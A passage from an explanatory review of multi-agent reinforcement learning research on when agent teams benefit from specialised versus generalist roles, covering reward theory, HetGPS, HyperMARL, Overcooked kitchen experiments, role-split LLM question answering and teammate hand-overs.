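The foragers need not have different roles, however. In this comparison, agents are "identical" only if they do the same thing at the same time, so four generalists who walk to different items would count as heterogeneous. A positive gain is therefore a reason for agents to behave differently, but not necessarily a reason to give them narrow roles.

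### Testing the reward theory

Amir and colleagues tested their predictions in games of increasing difficulty. In the simplest, four agents chose how to divide their effort among four tasks and immediately received a shared reward. They tried all nine combinations of minimum, average and maximum, with and without letting agents split their effort. After 12 million steps of training, the gains matched the theory exactly.

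They then used the same rules in Multi-goal-capture, where agents have to travel to goals and an agent's effort depends on how close it is to each one. The size of the gains changed because agents had to move to reach their target efforts. But the gains were positive only for the two combinations the theory predicted, which use the maximum within each goal and either the minimum or the average across goals.

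Some other combinations produced negative gains. This can't happen if both teams learn perfectly, because agents that are allowed to differ can also behave alike. In the experiment, the agents allowed to differ had separate networks, while the others shared one, so a negative gain probably reflects a problem with learning.

The theory also predicted which rewards favoured agents behaving differently from each other in a game of tag, where two learning agents chased two scripted opponents. When the reward combined a maximum and a minimum, the chasers earned it only once they had caught both opponents, which encouraged them to split up. In a football drill, where one agent tried to score while the other blocked an opponent, the theory still predicted well even though the reward it covers was only part of the total.

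When Amir and colleagues let agents with a shared network sense each other, the agents learned to split up and the measured gain disappeared, so observing a partner can evidently serve the same purpose as an agent label. The experiments therefore support a conclusion about which behaviour is useful, but provide little evidence about whether separate networks are the best way to produce it.

### Searching for tasks that favour difference

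Working out the gain by hand becomes difficult in a complicated environment. Amir and colleagues therefore developed Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search, or HetGPS, which looks for environments where the gain is large. It trains two teams, one with separate networks and one with a shared network, while adjusting the environment around them:

1. Both teams play in the current environment.
2. HetGPS subtracts the shared-network team's return from the other team's.
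3. It calculates how small changes to the environment's settings would affect this difference, then adjusts them to increase it.
4. The teams continue training, and the cycle repeats.

Step 3 requires a simulator that can calculate the effect of such changes directly, which is faster than trying many environments at random. Reversing the adjustment makes the program search for environments where identical behaviour is good enough.

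Amir and colleagues used HetGPS to change the reward rules in Multi-goal-capture. In one version, each rule was a *soft-max*, a weighted average with an adjustable setting t. It is an ordinary average at t = 0, and it approaches the maximum as t becomes large and positive or the minimum as t becomes large and negative. If two agents put efforts of 1 and 0 into a task, the score at t = 2 is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, whereas two efforts of 0.5 still score 0.5.

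Both rules started as averages, which give no gain. HetGPS moved the rule within goals towards the maximum and the rule across goals towards the minimum, in line with the theory. It did the same with another family of rules, which used powers and started as plain sums.

The agreement between HetGPS's results and the theorems is useful because HetGPS had no access to the theorems. But in this test it could only choose reward rules of the kind the theory covers, and could not move a wall or add a pot. Mieczkowski and colleagues study how an environment's physical rules interact with the reward, a question that Amir and colleagues leave open.

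### Taking turns at one pot

The theories can lead to different predictions for the same kitchen. Suppose there is only one pot, and filling it and serving are each a full-time job for one cook. Mieczkowski and colleagues would expect specialists, because two generalists making their own soups would keep waiting for the pot. In Amir and colleagues' theory, the score for filling the pot depends on the total time the cooks spend on it, up to the most the pot can use. One cook filling it all day gives the same score as two cooks each filling it for half the day, so the heterogeneity gain is zero.

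The disagreement comes from how the two theories treat turn-taking. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who swap roles instead of cooking independently. Amir and colleagues' allocation model lets agents divide their time, but switching tasks takes no time or effort unless the environment adds a penalty.

Cooks can lose little time to switching jobs if they swap rarely. If a team finishes a soup every 30 steps and loses 6 steps whenever the cooks change places, swapping after every soup takes 6 of every 36 steps, or about 17% of their time. Swapping after every ten soups takes 6 of every 306 steps, or about 2%. The cooks would still divide the work at every moment, and both would continue to practise every job.

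These cooks are generalists under the definition based on role breadth, so a task can favour dividing the work without favouring agents that can do only one part of it. Their specialisation index would be 1 over any stretch between swaps, but 0 over a whole game if they took equal turns. Amir and colleagues let effort describe either a single step or a whole episode, so the same team can look heterogeneous or homogeneous depending on the period.

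Both theories also treat the agents as equally capable, which rules out the kind of gain that Ricardo found in trade between England and Portugal. Suppose that one cook takes 10 steps to fill a pot and 20 to serve a soup, while the other takes 20 to fill a pot and 10 to serve. If we ignore cooking time and there is enough equipment for both, S is 2, the highest value for a pair. Working separately, they make two soups every 30 steps, but if each does only its faster job, they make three. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that differences in skill can favour specialists even when a task is easy to do in parallel.

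S also does not include the time that agents spend avoiding and waiting for each other as a team grows. For example, a large kitchen may have enough pots for ten cooks but too little floor space for them all. Mieczkowski and colleagues therefore describe S as an upper limit on the benefit of adding a generalist.

### Hand-overs and rescues

The kitchen experiments and the reward theory both use a shared reward, so the task changes only how often a partner needs help and how much that help achieves.

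When one cook fills the only pot and the other serves, each soup involves at least one hand-over, even if the pot is the only place where they exchange anything. Two generalists with a pot each can work without any hand-overs. Counting hand-overs in the 81 specialist and 59 generalist teams would probably show many more among the specialists, but much of the difference would come from the number of pots.

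A fair comparison would therefore put both kinds of team in the same kitchen, ideally one where they make about the same amount of soup. Mieczkowski and colleagues mention that specialist and generalist solutions are equally good for some tasks, and treat these tasks as a difficulty for their model. Such tasks would suit a study of help well, because the experimenter could change role breadth without making one team much less productive.

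Stepping in follows a different pattern from supplying. By definition, a pair of generalists works S times as fast as one alone, so a generalist whose partner breaks down still produces 1/S of the pair's output. That is half in the two-pot kitchen and three quarters in the one-pot kitchen. A strict specialist left alone produces nothing in either kitchen.

Knowing a partner's job is therefore particularly useful in tasks that discourage agents from learning it. A surviving generalist can carry on as before in a kitchen with two pots, but in a kitchen with one, the cook that normally fills the pot has to start serving as well. If it can, the team loses only a quarter of what two generalists would have made. The best team for a one-pot kitchen may therefore be one that divides the work but trains both cooks for all of it, if there are enough resources for the extra training.

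The reward rules also affect whether a little help is worth giving. In the example of the two robots and two bridges, suppose a fault leaves one robot with only 0.4 units of effort, all of which it spends on its own bridge, while its partner has a full unit. If efforts add up within each bridge and the team's reward is the lower of the two bridges' scores, the team starts at 0.4. Every bit of effort the healthy robot moves to the other bridge raises the reward, until it has moved 0.3 units and both bridges score 0.7.

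If only the better inspection of each bridge counts, the first 0.4 units of help achieve nothing, because they repeat what the faulty robot has already done. The healthy robot does best by dividing its effort equally between the bridges, which raises the team's reward from 0.4 to 0.5. The same rule that made it worthwhile for the robots to take separate bridges therefore leaves much less to gain from helping. It also makes helping harder to learn by trial and error, since a robot that helps only a little inspects its own bridge less well without changing the team's reward.

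## What it costs to learn one role or many

An agent that can do every job is useful to its partner, but it has to learn every job first. This extra learning may explain why the successful pairs that Mieczkowski and colleagues trained often specialised even when there was room for two generalists. If they did so only because it was the easiest plan to learn, a designer who sees trained agents specialise should not conclude that the task needs specialists.

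### What a narrow role saves

Making a three-onion soup takes nine of the high-level actions that the specialisation index counts. A cook picks up an onion and puts it in the pot, does this twice more, then fetches a bowl, fills it and serves. A beginner choosing at random among these five kinds of action would have a 1 in 5⁹ chance, or about 1 in 2 million, of getting all nine in the right order. If two agents split the work and still chose at random, an onion cook with only two actions would have a 1 in 64 chance of filling the pot, and a server with the other three would have a 1 in 27 chance of doing its part, so the chance that both succeed would be 1 in 1,728. Small rewards for useful steps make real training easier than this, but having fewer choices still helps.

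That calculation assumes that somebody has limited each cook to a role, but cooks that are free to do anything can also end up specialising. Suppose that two specialists make 10 soups per game and two skilled generalists would make 13, but a pair makes only 8 while one cook is still learning the other's job, because the learner gets in the way. Training proceeds by small steps, and every small step away from the specialists' plan lowers the reward, so training will probably leave the cooks at this *local optimum*, a solution that is better than anything close to it but not the best overall.

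Broad roles take the most experience to learn when each agent has its own network, because each agent must learn every job from its own experience. A shared network pools the agents' experience. In 10 million steps of a two-cook game, it can learn from 20 million observations, and what it learns from one cook's serving can improve the other's. Specialists gain less from pooling because less of what one learns is useful to the other. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave each cook its own network, which made it harder for generalists to emerge.

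### Larger kitchens, more specialists

Mieczkowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.383 between grid size and the specialisation index across their 3,200 kitchens. The correlation held when they controlled for bottlenecks such as the number of pots and narrow passages. Their explanation is that larger kitchens take more exploring, and that agents simplify what they have to learn by keeping to a few paths and workstations.

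Task parallelizability doesn't explain this result, because longer walks make the time spent cooking in a single pot a smaller part of the job, which should favour generalists. Dividing the work might still be faster in a large kitchen, where passing an onion across a counter can save a long walk, so the correlation doesn't show that the agents settled on an inferior plan.

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran a third experiment, in which they enlarged a kitchen without changing the best strategy. The cooks could walk on the extra floor in one condition but could not reach it in the other. With seven kitchen sizes, two recipes and ten training runs for each combination, the two conditions required 280 runs in total. Unreachable floor makes no difference to the cooking, but it can make learning harder because each cook's network receives 27 numbers for every square of the grid. The input grows from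 675 numbers in a five-by-five kitchen to 2,700 in a ten-by-ten one.

The averages for the smallest and largest kitchens, and the correlations with size across all seven, were as follows.

| Recipe | Extra floor | Index, smallest to largest | Reward, smallest to largest | Correlation of size with index | Correlation of size with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One onion | Reachable | 0.75 to 1.00 | 24.8 to 24.3 | 0.79 | −0.25 |
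| One onion | Unreachable | 0.75 to 0.58 | 24.8 to 26.3 | −0.59 | 0.06 |
| Three onions | Reachable | 0.31 to 0.75 | 13.7 to 6.7 | 0.75 | −0.86 |
| Three onions | Unreachable | 0.31 to 0.71 | 13.7 to 6.5 | −0.04 | −0.69 |

The result for the three-onion recipe, when the cooks could reach the extra floor, fits their explanation best. As the kitchen grew, the cooks specialised more and earned about half as much reward, although Mieczkowski and colleagues give two generalists as the best strategy for this recipe. With the one-onion recipe, the cooks also specialised more when they could reach the extra floor, but their reward hardly changed, so specialising may not have hurt their performance.

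The evidence from kitchens enlarged with unreachable floor is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Mieczkowski and colleagues write in the main text that agents specialise more as the grid grows, even when the area they can explore stays the same, but their appendix reports no significant trend in the specialisation index for either recipe. For the three-onion recipe, the index was higher in all six enlarged kitchens than in the smallest, but it jumped to 0.99 at the first enlargement and then mostly fell. Several of these averages come from only five or six runs, because the cooks took no meaningful actions in the others.

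Unreachable floor space probably lowered the reward for three-onion soup. The appendix gives two correlations between them, a significant −0.43 in the text and a non-significant −0.69 in a table. The significance levels fit if the first was calculated over 49 individual runs and the second over seven averages, which would explain the difference.

The floor plan also affected specialisation. With one-onion soup, every run in a kitchen with a single divider ended in full specialisation, but just under half of the runs in Counter Circuit produced specialists. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that the divider led both cooks to the same area, while Counter Circuit let them work in separate areas or follow each other around. Yet in the first experiment, which averaged over many recipes and workstation arrangements, Counter Circuit was one of the most specialised kitchens, with an average index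 of 0.83.

These results make it likely that learning difficulty accounts for some of the specialisation in large kitchens. They don't show how much reward the cooks lost by specialising, because cooks that learn badly may earn little in any role. A simple check would be to program two generalists by hand and run them in the largest kitchen. If they earned much more than the trained specialists, the specialists' division of labour would have been a failure of learning.

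### When identical agents have to split up

A shared network makes broad roles cheaper, but can make it difficult for agents to divide the work. Suppose that two empty-handed cooks observe exactly the same thing and share a network with no labels. If each goes to the onions with probability p and to the bowls otherwise, the chance that they split up is

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half. For four such agents with four jobs, the best possible chance is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. In a kitchen, a lucky split can last, because a cook that holds an onion no longer observes the same thing as one that holds a bowl. Other tasks may offer no such clue.

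Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared shared and separate networks in two small games. The Specialisation Game rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the Synchronisation Game rewards them for choosing the same one. At each step, every agent could see what all of them had chosen before. The average rewards after training were:

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared, no labels | Shared, with labels |
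|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Separate networks did best when agents had to differ, and a shared network without labels did best when they had to match. Labels helped the shared network when agents had to differ, but it still did much worse than separate networks. The problem therefore lies in training rather than in what a labelled network can represent.

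### How lessons for different roles interfere

Training changes a network's weights along the *gradient*, the direction that most quickly increases expected reward. When agents share a network, each contributes its own gradient, and training uses the sum. In a network with two weights, if the onion cook's gradient is (1, 0.5) and the server's is (−1, 0.5), the sum is (0, 1). Training then raises the second weight but leaves the first unchanged, although raising the first would have helped the onion cook and lowering it would have helped the server.

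Tessera and colleagues measured this conflict by the cosine similarity between agents' gradients:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For the two cooks it is −0.6. In the Specialisation Game, a shared network that received both a label and the agent's observations had conflicting gradients. When Tessera and colleagues gave the network only the label, the similarity rose to nearly 0, and the agents earned more at every team size tested.

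The agents did better with less information, which suggests that mixing labels with observations was part of the problem. Removing observations isn't practical, since a cook that can't see the pot can't tell when the soup is ready. But the result suggests that a network might specialise more easily if it processed the label identifying the agent separately from what that agent sees.

### Different weights from one network

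Earlier researchers tackled the problem by building roles into the learning method. Two examples from 2020 are ROMA, in which roles emerge during training, and RODE, which learns roles that divide a task into parts. Mieczkowski and colleagues credit RODE with the idea that specialising narrows the range of actions an agent must consider, but criticise this research for often assuming that specialisation is always desirable. Tessera and colleagues object that earlier remedies often change the objective agents learn to maximise, or require the designer to know in advance how different the agents should be.

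HyperMARL, their own method, uses a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network. If eᵢ is a label or learned description of agent i, the hypernetwork h produces that agent's policy weights:

θᵢ = h(eᵢ)

The agent's policy then receives only observations. In the simplest version,

θᵢ = wᵢ + b

where wᵢ belongs to agent i alone and b is common to all the agents. Whatever every cook needs, such as a way around the counter, can go into b, and whatever only the server needs can go into its own w. Without b, the agents would have entirely separate policies. A more flexible version adds further layers and learns the descriptions eᵢ during training.

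The hypernetwork's gradient is a sum over agents, Σ JᵢZᵢ. Zᵢ averages what agent i's experience implies about its policy weights, and Jᵢ converts this into changes to the hypernetwork. Jᵢ depends only on the agent's description and the hypernetwork's current weights, so random events in an agent's game do not affect it. Two agents may still need opposite changes, but Tessera and colleagues measured less conflict than in an ordinary labelled network.

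HyperMARL was tested in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. In Dispersion, where four agents have to behave differently, it earned as much reward as separate networks and produced policies that differed about as much, while ordinary shared networks did worse. It also outperformed a shared network in a task where 17 agents jointly controlled a simulated humanoid body. Feeding observations into the hypernetwork along with the agent's description worsened performance in both tasks, which supports the idea that keeping the two inputs separate matters.

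HyperMARL did not force agents to differ. In a navigation task, the learned descriptions of four agents with the same goal became more alike during training. When the agents had different goals, their descriptions stayed about as far apart as they had started. In a combat game that suits identical behaviour, HyperMARL matched ordinary shared networks by the end of training, though some of those networks learned slightly faster on the simpler maps.

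Interference did less harm in navigation with two or four agents, where labelled shared networks kept up with other methods even when the agents had different goals. Tessera and colleagues think this was because agents received rewards often. A drawback of HyperMARL is that its hypernetwork can have many more weights to train than the policies it produces.

These experiments measured reward, differences in behaviour and the stability of training, but not how much agents helped each other. The design might still let one agent step in for another. If the onion cook received the server's description in place of its own, the hypernetwork would give it the server's whole policy. The team could then use specialists that change roles in an emergency, provided that they had some signal for when to change. Tessera and colleagues did not test this, and the server's policy might work poorly from parts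 of the kitchen that the server never visited.

### Learning everything before specialising

A designer can also train agents broadly at some times and narrowly at others. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this approach in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*. They worked with single agents, so their "generalist" is a policy for all variations of a task, and a "specialist" masters only some of them. Such a generalist need not know several roles in a team, but it faces a similar learning problem.

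Jia and colleagues' generalists learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. They illustrate why with a maze in which a long corridor leads to five branches, each with a goal at the end. The agent is given a number for the goal it should reach, but the number doesn't matter at first because the corridor leads to every goal. The agent soon learned to move right and ignore the number, so it went to the middle goal whichever goal it was assigned.

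Jia and colleagues call this "catastrophic ignorance". Generalists can also suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new situations damages what a network had learned about old ones. The proposed remedy has three steps:

1. Train a generalist on every variation until its performance levels off.
2. Make copies of it, and train each copy on a few of the variations that the generalist handles worst.
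3. Record the specialists' successful attempts, and resume training the generalist with extra rewards derived from these demonstrations.

In the maze, each of five specialists had only one goal to reach, so it could succeed without understanding the number. Their demonstrations showed the generalist how to reach the goals, and it then learned to use the number. For most tasks in a set of video games with 1,024 training levels each, Jia and colleagues found that dividing the generalist's worst 300 levels among 75 specialists was enough. Starting the specialists before the generalist's performance had levelled off was less efficient, because it wasted the generalist's fast early learning. The original method assigned tasks to specialists at random, while a follow-up, *GSL-PCD* (2024), groups them by the features of three-dimensional scans.

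Another reason cooks with reliable partners may not learn to help is that they may learn to ignore signs that a partner is stuck, just as the agent in the maze corridor ignored the number. Specialists could in principle demonstrate rescues to a generalist cook, but the specialists would first have to train with partners that need rescuing.

In *Breaking the Mold*, Juang, Cao and colleagues (2024) also began with common training but ended with specialists. Their method, Comparative Advantage Maximization, first trains one labelled network to control a whole population of agents. It then trains an individual policy for each agent against the common one, so that each agent can exploit what it does better than the rest.

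Juang and colleagues tested specialist training in *Naruto Mobile*, a one-on-one fighting game with more than 300 characters that differ in speed, range and special skills. Among eight agents, the specialists' win rates were 13.2% better overall than those of agents trained with an existing population method, although one agent did not improve. In a second comparison, with populations of 8 and 50, specialising improved 14 of the 16 agents tested and made two worse. The average distance between agents' patterns of skill use rose from 0.921 to 1.059, which the researchers report as a 14.9% increase in "behavioural diversity".

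These gains come from a two-player zero-sum game, so they are not evidence about cooperation. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training specialists received. Juang and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy for each agent takes considerable time in large populations, and the resources they list include 5,300 processors running for about 180 hours.

Nonetheless, starting from common training may be a promising way to produce specialists that can step in for a partner. A server that began as a copy of a generalist has practised handling onions, whereas one that trained only as a server has not. The copy may have forgotten how after millions of steps of serving, and neither Jia and colleagues nor Juang and colleagues tested specialists on a partner's job.

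### Training a searcher and an answerer

Language models can also be trained with either one policy for a whole task or separate policies for its parts. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) divide question answering into two roles, a method they call Divide and Cooperate (DAC). A searcher sends queries to a search engine and decides when it has found enough. A generator then reads the documents and writes the answer.

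A shared reward for correct answers would sometimes punish the wrong role. A searcher could find the right documents and get no reward because the generator misread them, or a generator could get no reward because the searcher gave it useless documents. Rewarding the searcher whenever its documents contain the answer is also flawed, because the generator may not be able to use them.

DAC lets the generator abstain during training. An outside check decides whether the evidence was sufficient, which in these experiments mostly meant looking for the correct answer's text in the documents. The rewards are then:

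| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

The searcher therefore earns a reward only for evidence that the generator accepts, but keeps the reward even if the generator then answers wrongly. DAC also credits individual searches by running the generator after each one and rewarding the searcher for the change in its score. If the first search finds nothing useful and the second finds sufficient evidence that the generator accepts, the second gets all the credit. If a third search made the generator abstain, the searcher would lose 1 point.

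These rules can make the generator too cautious. Suppose it judges the evidence to be sufficient with probability q, and answers correctly with probability c when it is. Answering has an expected reward of qc and abstaining has an expected reward of 1 − q, so answering pays only when

q > 1 / (1 + c)

A generator that is right half the time should abstain unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the evidence is sufficient. When it abstains out of caution, the searcher gets no reward for good work. Park and colleagues counter this by adding three distracting passages to some sufficient sets of documents, so that the generator practises answering from messy evidence.

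Across seven sets of questions, DAC answered 47.2% correctly with one language model, compared with 45.6% for the best alternatives. With an older model, it scored 42.3% against 40.3%. Removing the distracting passages from training lowered the first model's score by 2.6 points. Rewarding the searcher for correct final answers lowered the score by 1.6 points, and rewarding the searcher only for sufficient evidence lowered it by 2.2. How credit passes between the roles therefore has a modest effect on performance.

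One network learned both roles in these main results, so they do not show that separate specialists are better. An earlier version of the paper, *Divide and Cooperate*, describes a dedicated agent for each role, built from a small set of additional weights on top of a common model. Park and colleagues compare the two designs using such weights, with about the same total number for each. The shared version led slightly early in training, but the dedicated version finished ahead, by 46.6% to 45.2% with the newer model and 39.8% to 38.5% with the older one.

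This pattern fits the idea that pooling helps early and interference matters later. However, the two designs sometimes used different learning rates, which may have contributed to the gap. The single network also did best of all when Park and colleagues trained all its weights, so having more weights to adjust may matter more than having separate weights for each role.

Nearly all of these tests measure accuracy. Park and colleagues came closer to measuring help when they examined questions where the searcher had found sufficient evidence but the generator abstained. They kept the generator unchanged and gave it documents from searchers at later stages of training. The generator abstained less and answered more questions correctly, so the searcher had evidently learned to supply evidence that the generator could use. This only weakly suggests a general tendency to help, because supplying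 evidence is the searcher's whole job.

A generator that abstains could also prompt its partner to search again. When Park and colleagues forced the newer model to answer questions on which it had abstained, it was right only 10.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% on the rest. Its abstentions would therefore be a useful signal that it needs more evidence. But Park and colleagues switched abstention off for their main tests, and they mention using it to trigger further searches only as a possibility.

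## Whether trained teams help, and what happens when a partner changes

Most experiments on trained teams record little besides the team's reward. But a team can earn a high reward while one agent does nearly all the work, so researchers have to look at what each agent does to tell whether the agents help each other.

### Onions left on the counter

Biswas and colleagues applied their count of givers and receivers to four kinds of agent designed to work with unfamiliar partners. All four, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, learn in two stages. Self-play first produces a varied population of partners, and a new agent then trains with partners from that population for the usual shared reward.

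One test paired each agent with a scripted cook in Counter Circuit, the kitchen with a path around a central counter. The scripted cook put onions on the counter and left the other cook to pick them up, fill the pot and serve. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and earned no points. Both could make soup in the same kitchen when paired with copies of themselves, with HSP earning 120 points and FCP earning 60.

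Biswas and colleagues also recruited 36 people to play with the agents. In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of the hand-overs that people started. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, they ignored 37% to 41%. A team's reward correlated more strongly with its constructive hand-overs in Forced Coordination (0.81) than in Counter Circuit (0.19).

The layout of Forced Coordination makes the first correlation almost inevitable. The second suggests that when cooks can manage without hand-overs, a team's score is a poor guide to how many they make. In Counter Circuit, for example, COLE and HSP both scored 120 points when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive hand-overs and HSP averaged 1.8.

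An agent that leaves an onion on the counter may still be a good teammate. It may be making its own soups just as quickly, and the count doesn't include stepping in at all. But HSP and FCP can't have completed any soups of their own when they played with the scripted cook, because those teams scored nothing.

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for hand-overs to the reward for soup:

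r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

where r_teaming measures constructive hand-overs. FCP, MEP and HSP agents that trained with this reward handed over more and more during 5 million steps, while agents that trained for soup alone hardly changed. This is good evidence for the reward view, because the kitchen and the training methods stayed the same.

But the extra hand-overs did not produce noticeably more soup. The agents may have passed onions that their partners could have fetched just as easily, because passing them earned points. A designer who wants useful help would do better to reward hand-overs that save the team time, though these are much harder to identify.

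### The same training in three games

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play three cooperative games. Each agent chose from a menu of options such as "pick up an onion" or "clean the nearest dirt", and a planning program worked out the individual moves. Every agent received the team's reward and had its own small set of trainable weights added to a shared model.

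In Cleanup, where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, the agents divided the work without being told to. Three of the seven ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved, though Mao and Perrault checked who did what in only one training run. The cleaners gave up their own harvest to supply the eaters, as one would expect under a fully shared reward. The team averaged about 93 apples per game, but the average fell to 0.1 when Mao and Perrault made all seven agents share a single set of trainable weights. This fits Tessera and colleagues' finding that agents with a common network struggle to behave differently from one another.

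The same training had a different result in Asymmetric Advantages, an Overcooked kitchen in which a divider separates the cooks but each side has everything it needs to make soup. The pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups without using the counters. One agent chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did the later steps. The other chose to wait about 72% of the time. When each played alone, they delivered 4 and 2 soups, so both had learned the whole job.

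Mao and Perrault describe this team as one worker and one idler, which may slightly understate the second agent's contribution. The percentages count decisions rather than time, and a decision to wait probably takes less time than a decision to fetch an onion. The team also made 6.8 soups, while the first agent made only 4 alone, which suggests that the second agent contributed something. But neither agent handed the other anything, even though both could do every job and both received the full reward for every soup.

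The training method may have made idling easier to learn. Mao and Perrault had the agents play several games at a time and gave each game a score:

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the team's reward in that game, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the batch. Training makes all the choices in a game more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, whichever agent made them. Suppose that six games produce 4, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 8 soups. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.63, so both of the best games have a score of about 1.22. A cook that waited through one of those games gets as much encouragement to wait as its partner gets to fill the pot. Over enough games, useless choices should earn no net credit, but a batch of six leaves plenty of room for luck.

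In Forced Coordination, trained agents delivered an average of 7.57 soups together and none alone. They must have been handing things over, so the training method could produce cooperation. This only weakly supports the dependence view, because the layout made it impossible to deliver soup without cooperating.

A count of idle agents can also be misleading, as in the third game, Commons Harvest. Apples regrow on a patch only while at least one apple remains there, so agents that pick every apple destroy their own food supply. Before training, agents with the same menu stripped all six patches by about step 200. After training, about 2.5 patches survived to step 400, because roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited. The average number of apples rose from 77 to 98. Waiting helped here because it left food for the other agents and kept the patches alive, whereas in the kitchen it wasted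 a cook's time.

### Specialists who refuse other work

In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the effect of role breadth directly. They simulated a kitchen and varied how many agents refused tasks outside their own skill, a trait they call "skill assertion". The agents follow rules and do not learn.

The kitchen had two recipes. Steak is a serial task, in which agents must get the meat, grill it, plate it and serve it in that order. Onion soup is more parallel, because several agents can fetch and chop onions at once. Agents also differed in how readily they accepted requests for help, whether they started interactions, and whether they preferred to join an existing task or begin a new one.

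When every agent refused work outside its skill, the team completed significantly fewer meals. Agents that would only grill, for example, stood idle when they could have helped others. The loss was smaller when the specialists also communicated actively and preferred certain tasks, because they found suitable work earlier.

The idleness is not very surprising, since the rules told these agents to refuse. The simulation adds an estimate of the consequences, because one agent's refusal can hold up everybody who is waiting for its part of the meal. It also separates agents' willingness to help from their ability to do so. But Panny and colleagues do not report a separate result for willingness to accept requests for help, which would have tested more directly whether helpful agents make up for narrow roles.

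Specialists also worked mostly with others who shared their speciality. When everyone asserted their skills, the network of collaborations had an *assortativity* of 0.578, where about 0 means agents collaborate without regard to speciality and 1 means they collaborate only with agents who share it. Agents in this model collaborate by joining a task, and specialists naturally join the same tasks as others with the same skill. They may still depend on agents they never work with, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the dependence view, which suggests that a griller should be most concerned with whoever brings the meat.

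More collaboration was not always better either. Low communication costs increased soup output, but steaks were made faster when those costs were high. Low costs encouraged large groups to gather around a job that didn't need them. Agents that are quick to help can evidently get in the way when a recipe allows only one step at a time.

### Giving agents new roles

A team can also divide its work differently from one moment to the next. In *CORD*, Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that uses every agent's observations to assign each agent a role, which then influences its actions. They give the hypothetical example of a building team whose excavators hit hard rock, leaving some transporters with nothing to carry. The controller should have some of the transporters step in by switching roles and clearing the debris.

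The method is named for role diversity, and it encourages varied roles by increasing their *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability that is low when an agent nearly always gets the same role. Given what the agent itself observes, the entropy of its role has two parts:

H(role) = I(role; teammates) + H(role | teammates)

The first part is the variation that the teammates' situation accounts for, and the second is whatever variation remains. Increasing the first makes the controller respond to the rest of the team. Increasing the second keeps roles from becoming copies of each other. Matsuyama and colleagues therefore add two rewards to the one for the task:

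r = r_task + λ₁ r_influence + λ₂ r_difference

The influence reward measures how much the role assignment changes when the controller loses its information about teammates. For two agents, the difference reward is 1 − e^(−2d), where d is the distance between their role distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.86 when d is 1, so the controller gains much more from separating two similar roles than from pushing distinct ones further apart.

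Matsuyama and colleagues trained teams of two to four agents in a game about collecting resources and defending a home from invaders, then tested them in larger teams. In some tests, their method controlled only part of the team, and the rest followed unfamiliar policies that came with the game. In other versions, they either assigned roles at random or learned the assignment without the two additional rewards. The average rewards were as follows.

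| How agents get their roles | Training tasks | New team of five | Team of five with unfamiliar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9 | 118.4 | 110.0 |
| Learned from the task reward | 115.5 | 176.1 | 93.0 |
| Learned with both additional rewards | 138.5 | 183.4 | 139.2 |

Random role assignment is the closest these experiments come to rotating roles during training. It did badly when one method controlled the whole team, because agents often got unsuitable roles. But with unfamiliar teammates, it did better than an assignment learned from the task reward alone. Teams of six showed the same pattern. Agents that have had to act in whatever role they were given may rely less on their usual teammates.

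That explanation is uncertain because the agents still received random roles during the test. A cleaner experiment would rotate roles during training and let the agents choose sensibly afterwards. The comparison with the full method is more encouraging for designers. In that method, agents could take several roles and a controller responded to what teammates were doing. This team coped best in every column, and the method also had the best win rate in 8 of 12 tests with new teams or unfamiliar agents in a StarCraft combat game. However, its controller needs information from the whole team, which may be unavailable when an agent joins an unfamiliar team.

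Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested what happens when players start in each other's places. They trained simulated football teams, each with a large, slow goalkeeper, medium-sized defenders, and small, fast attackers. The players always started in the same formation during training, but started in a line in random order during the test.

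When the starting positions changed, players that were allowed to behave differently kept to the roles that suited their bodies. Players with identical policies all behaved alike, because they had been working out their roles from where they started. This favours the varied team, but its players had good reason to keep their old roles. A slow goalkeeper is probably the wrong player to cover for a missing attacker, even if it is able to.

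### How different should teammates be?

In their football experiments, Bettini and colleagues could set how differently the players behaved. They measured the difference by asking how far apart two players' actions would be if both were in the same situation, then averaging over situations and pairs of players. Each player's policy was a common part plus an individual part:

πᵢ = π_common + (target difference / current difference) × π_individual,ᵢ

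If the individual parts produce a difference of 0.4 and the target is 0.2, the method halves those parts. With a target of zero, every player follows the common policy.

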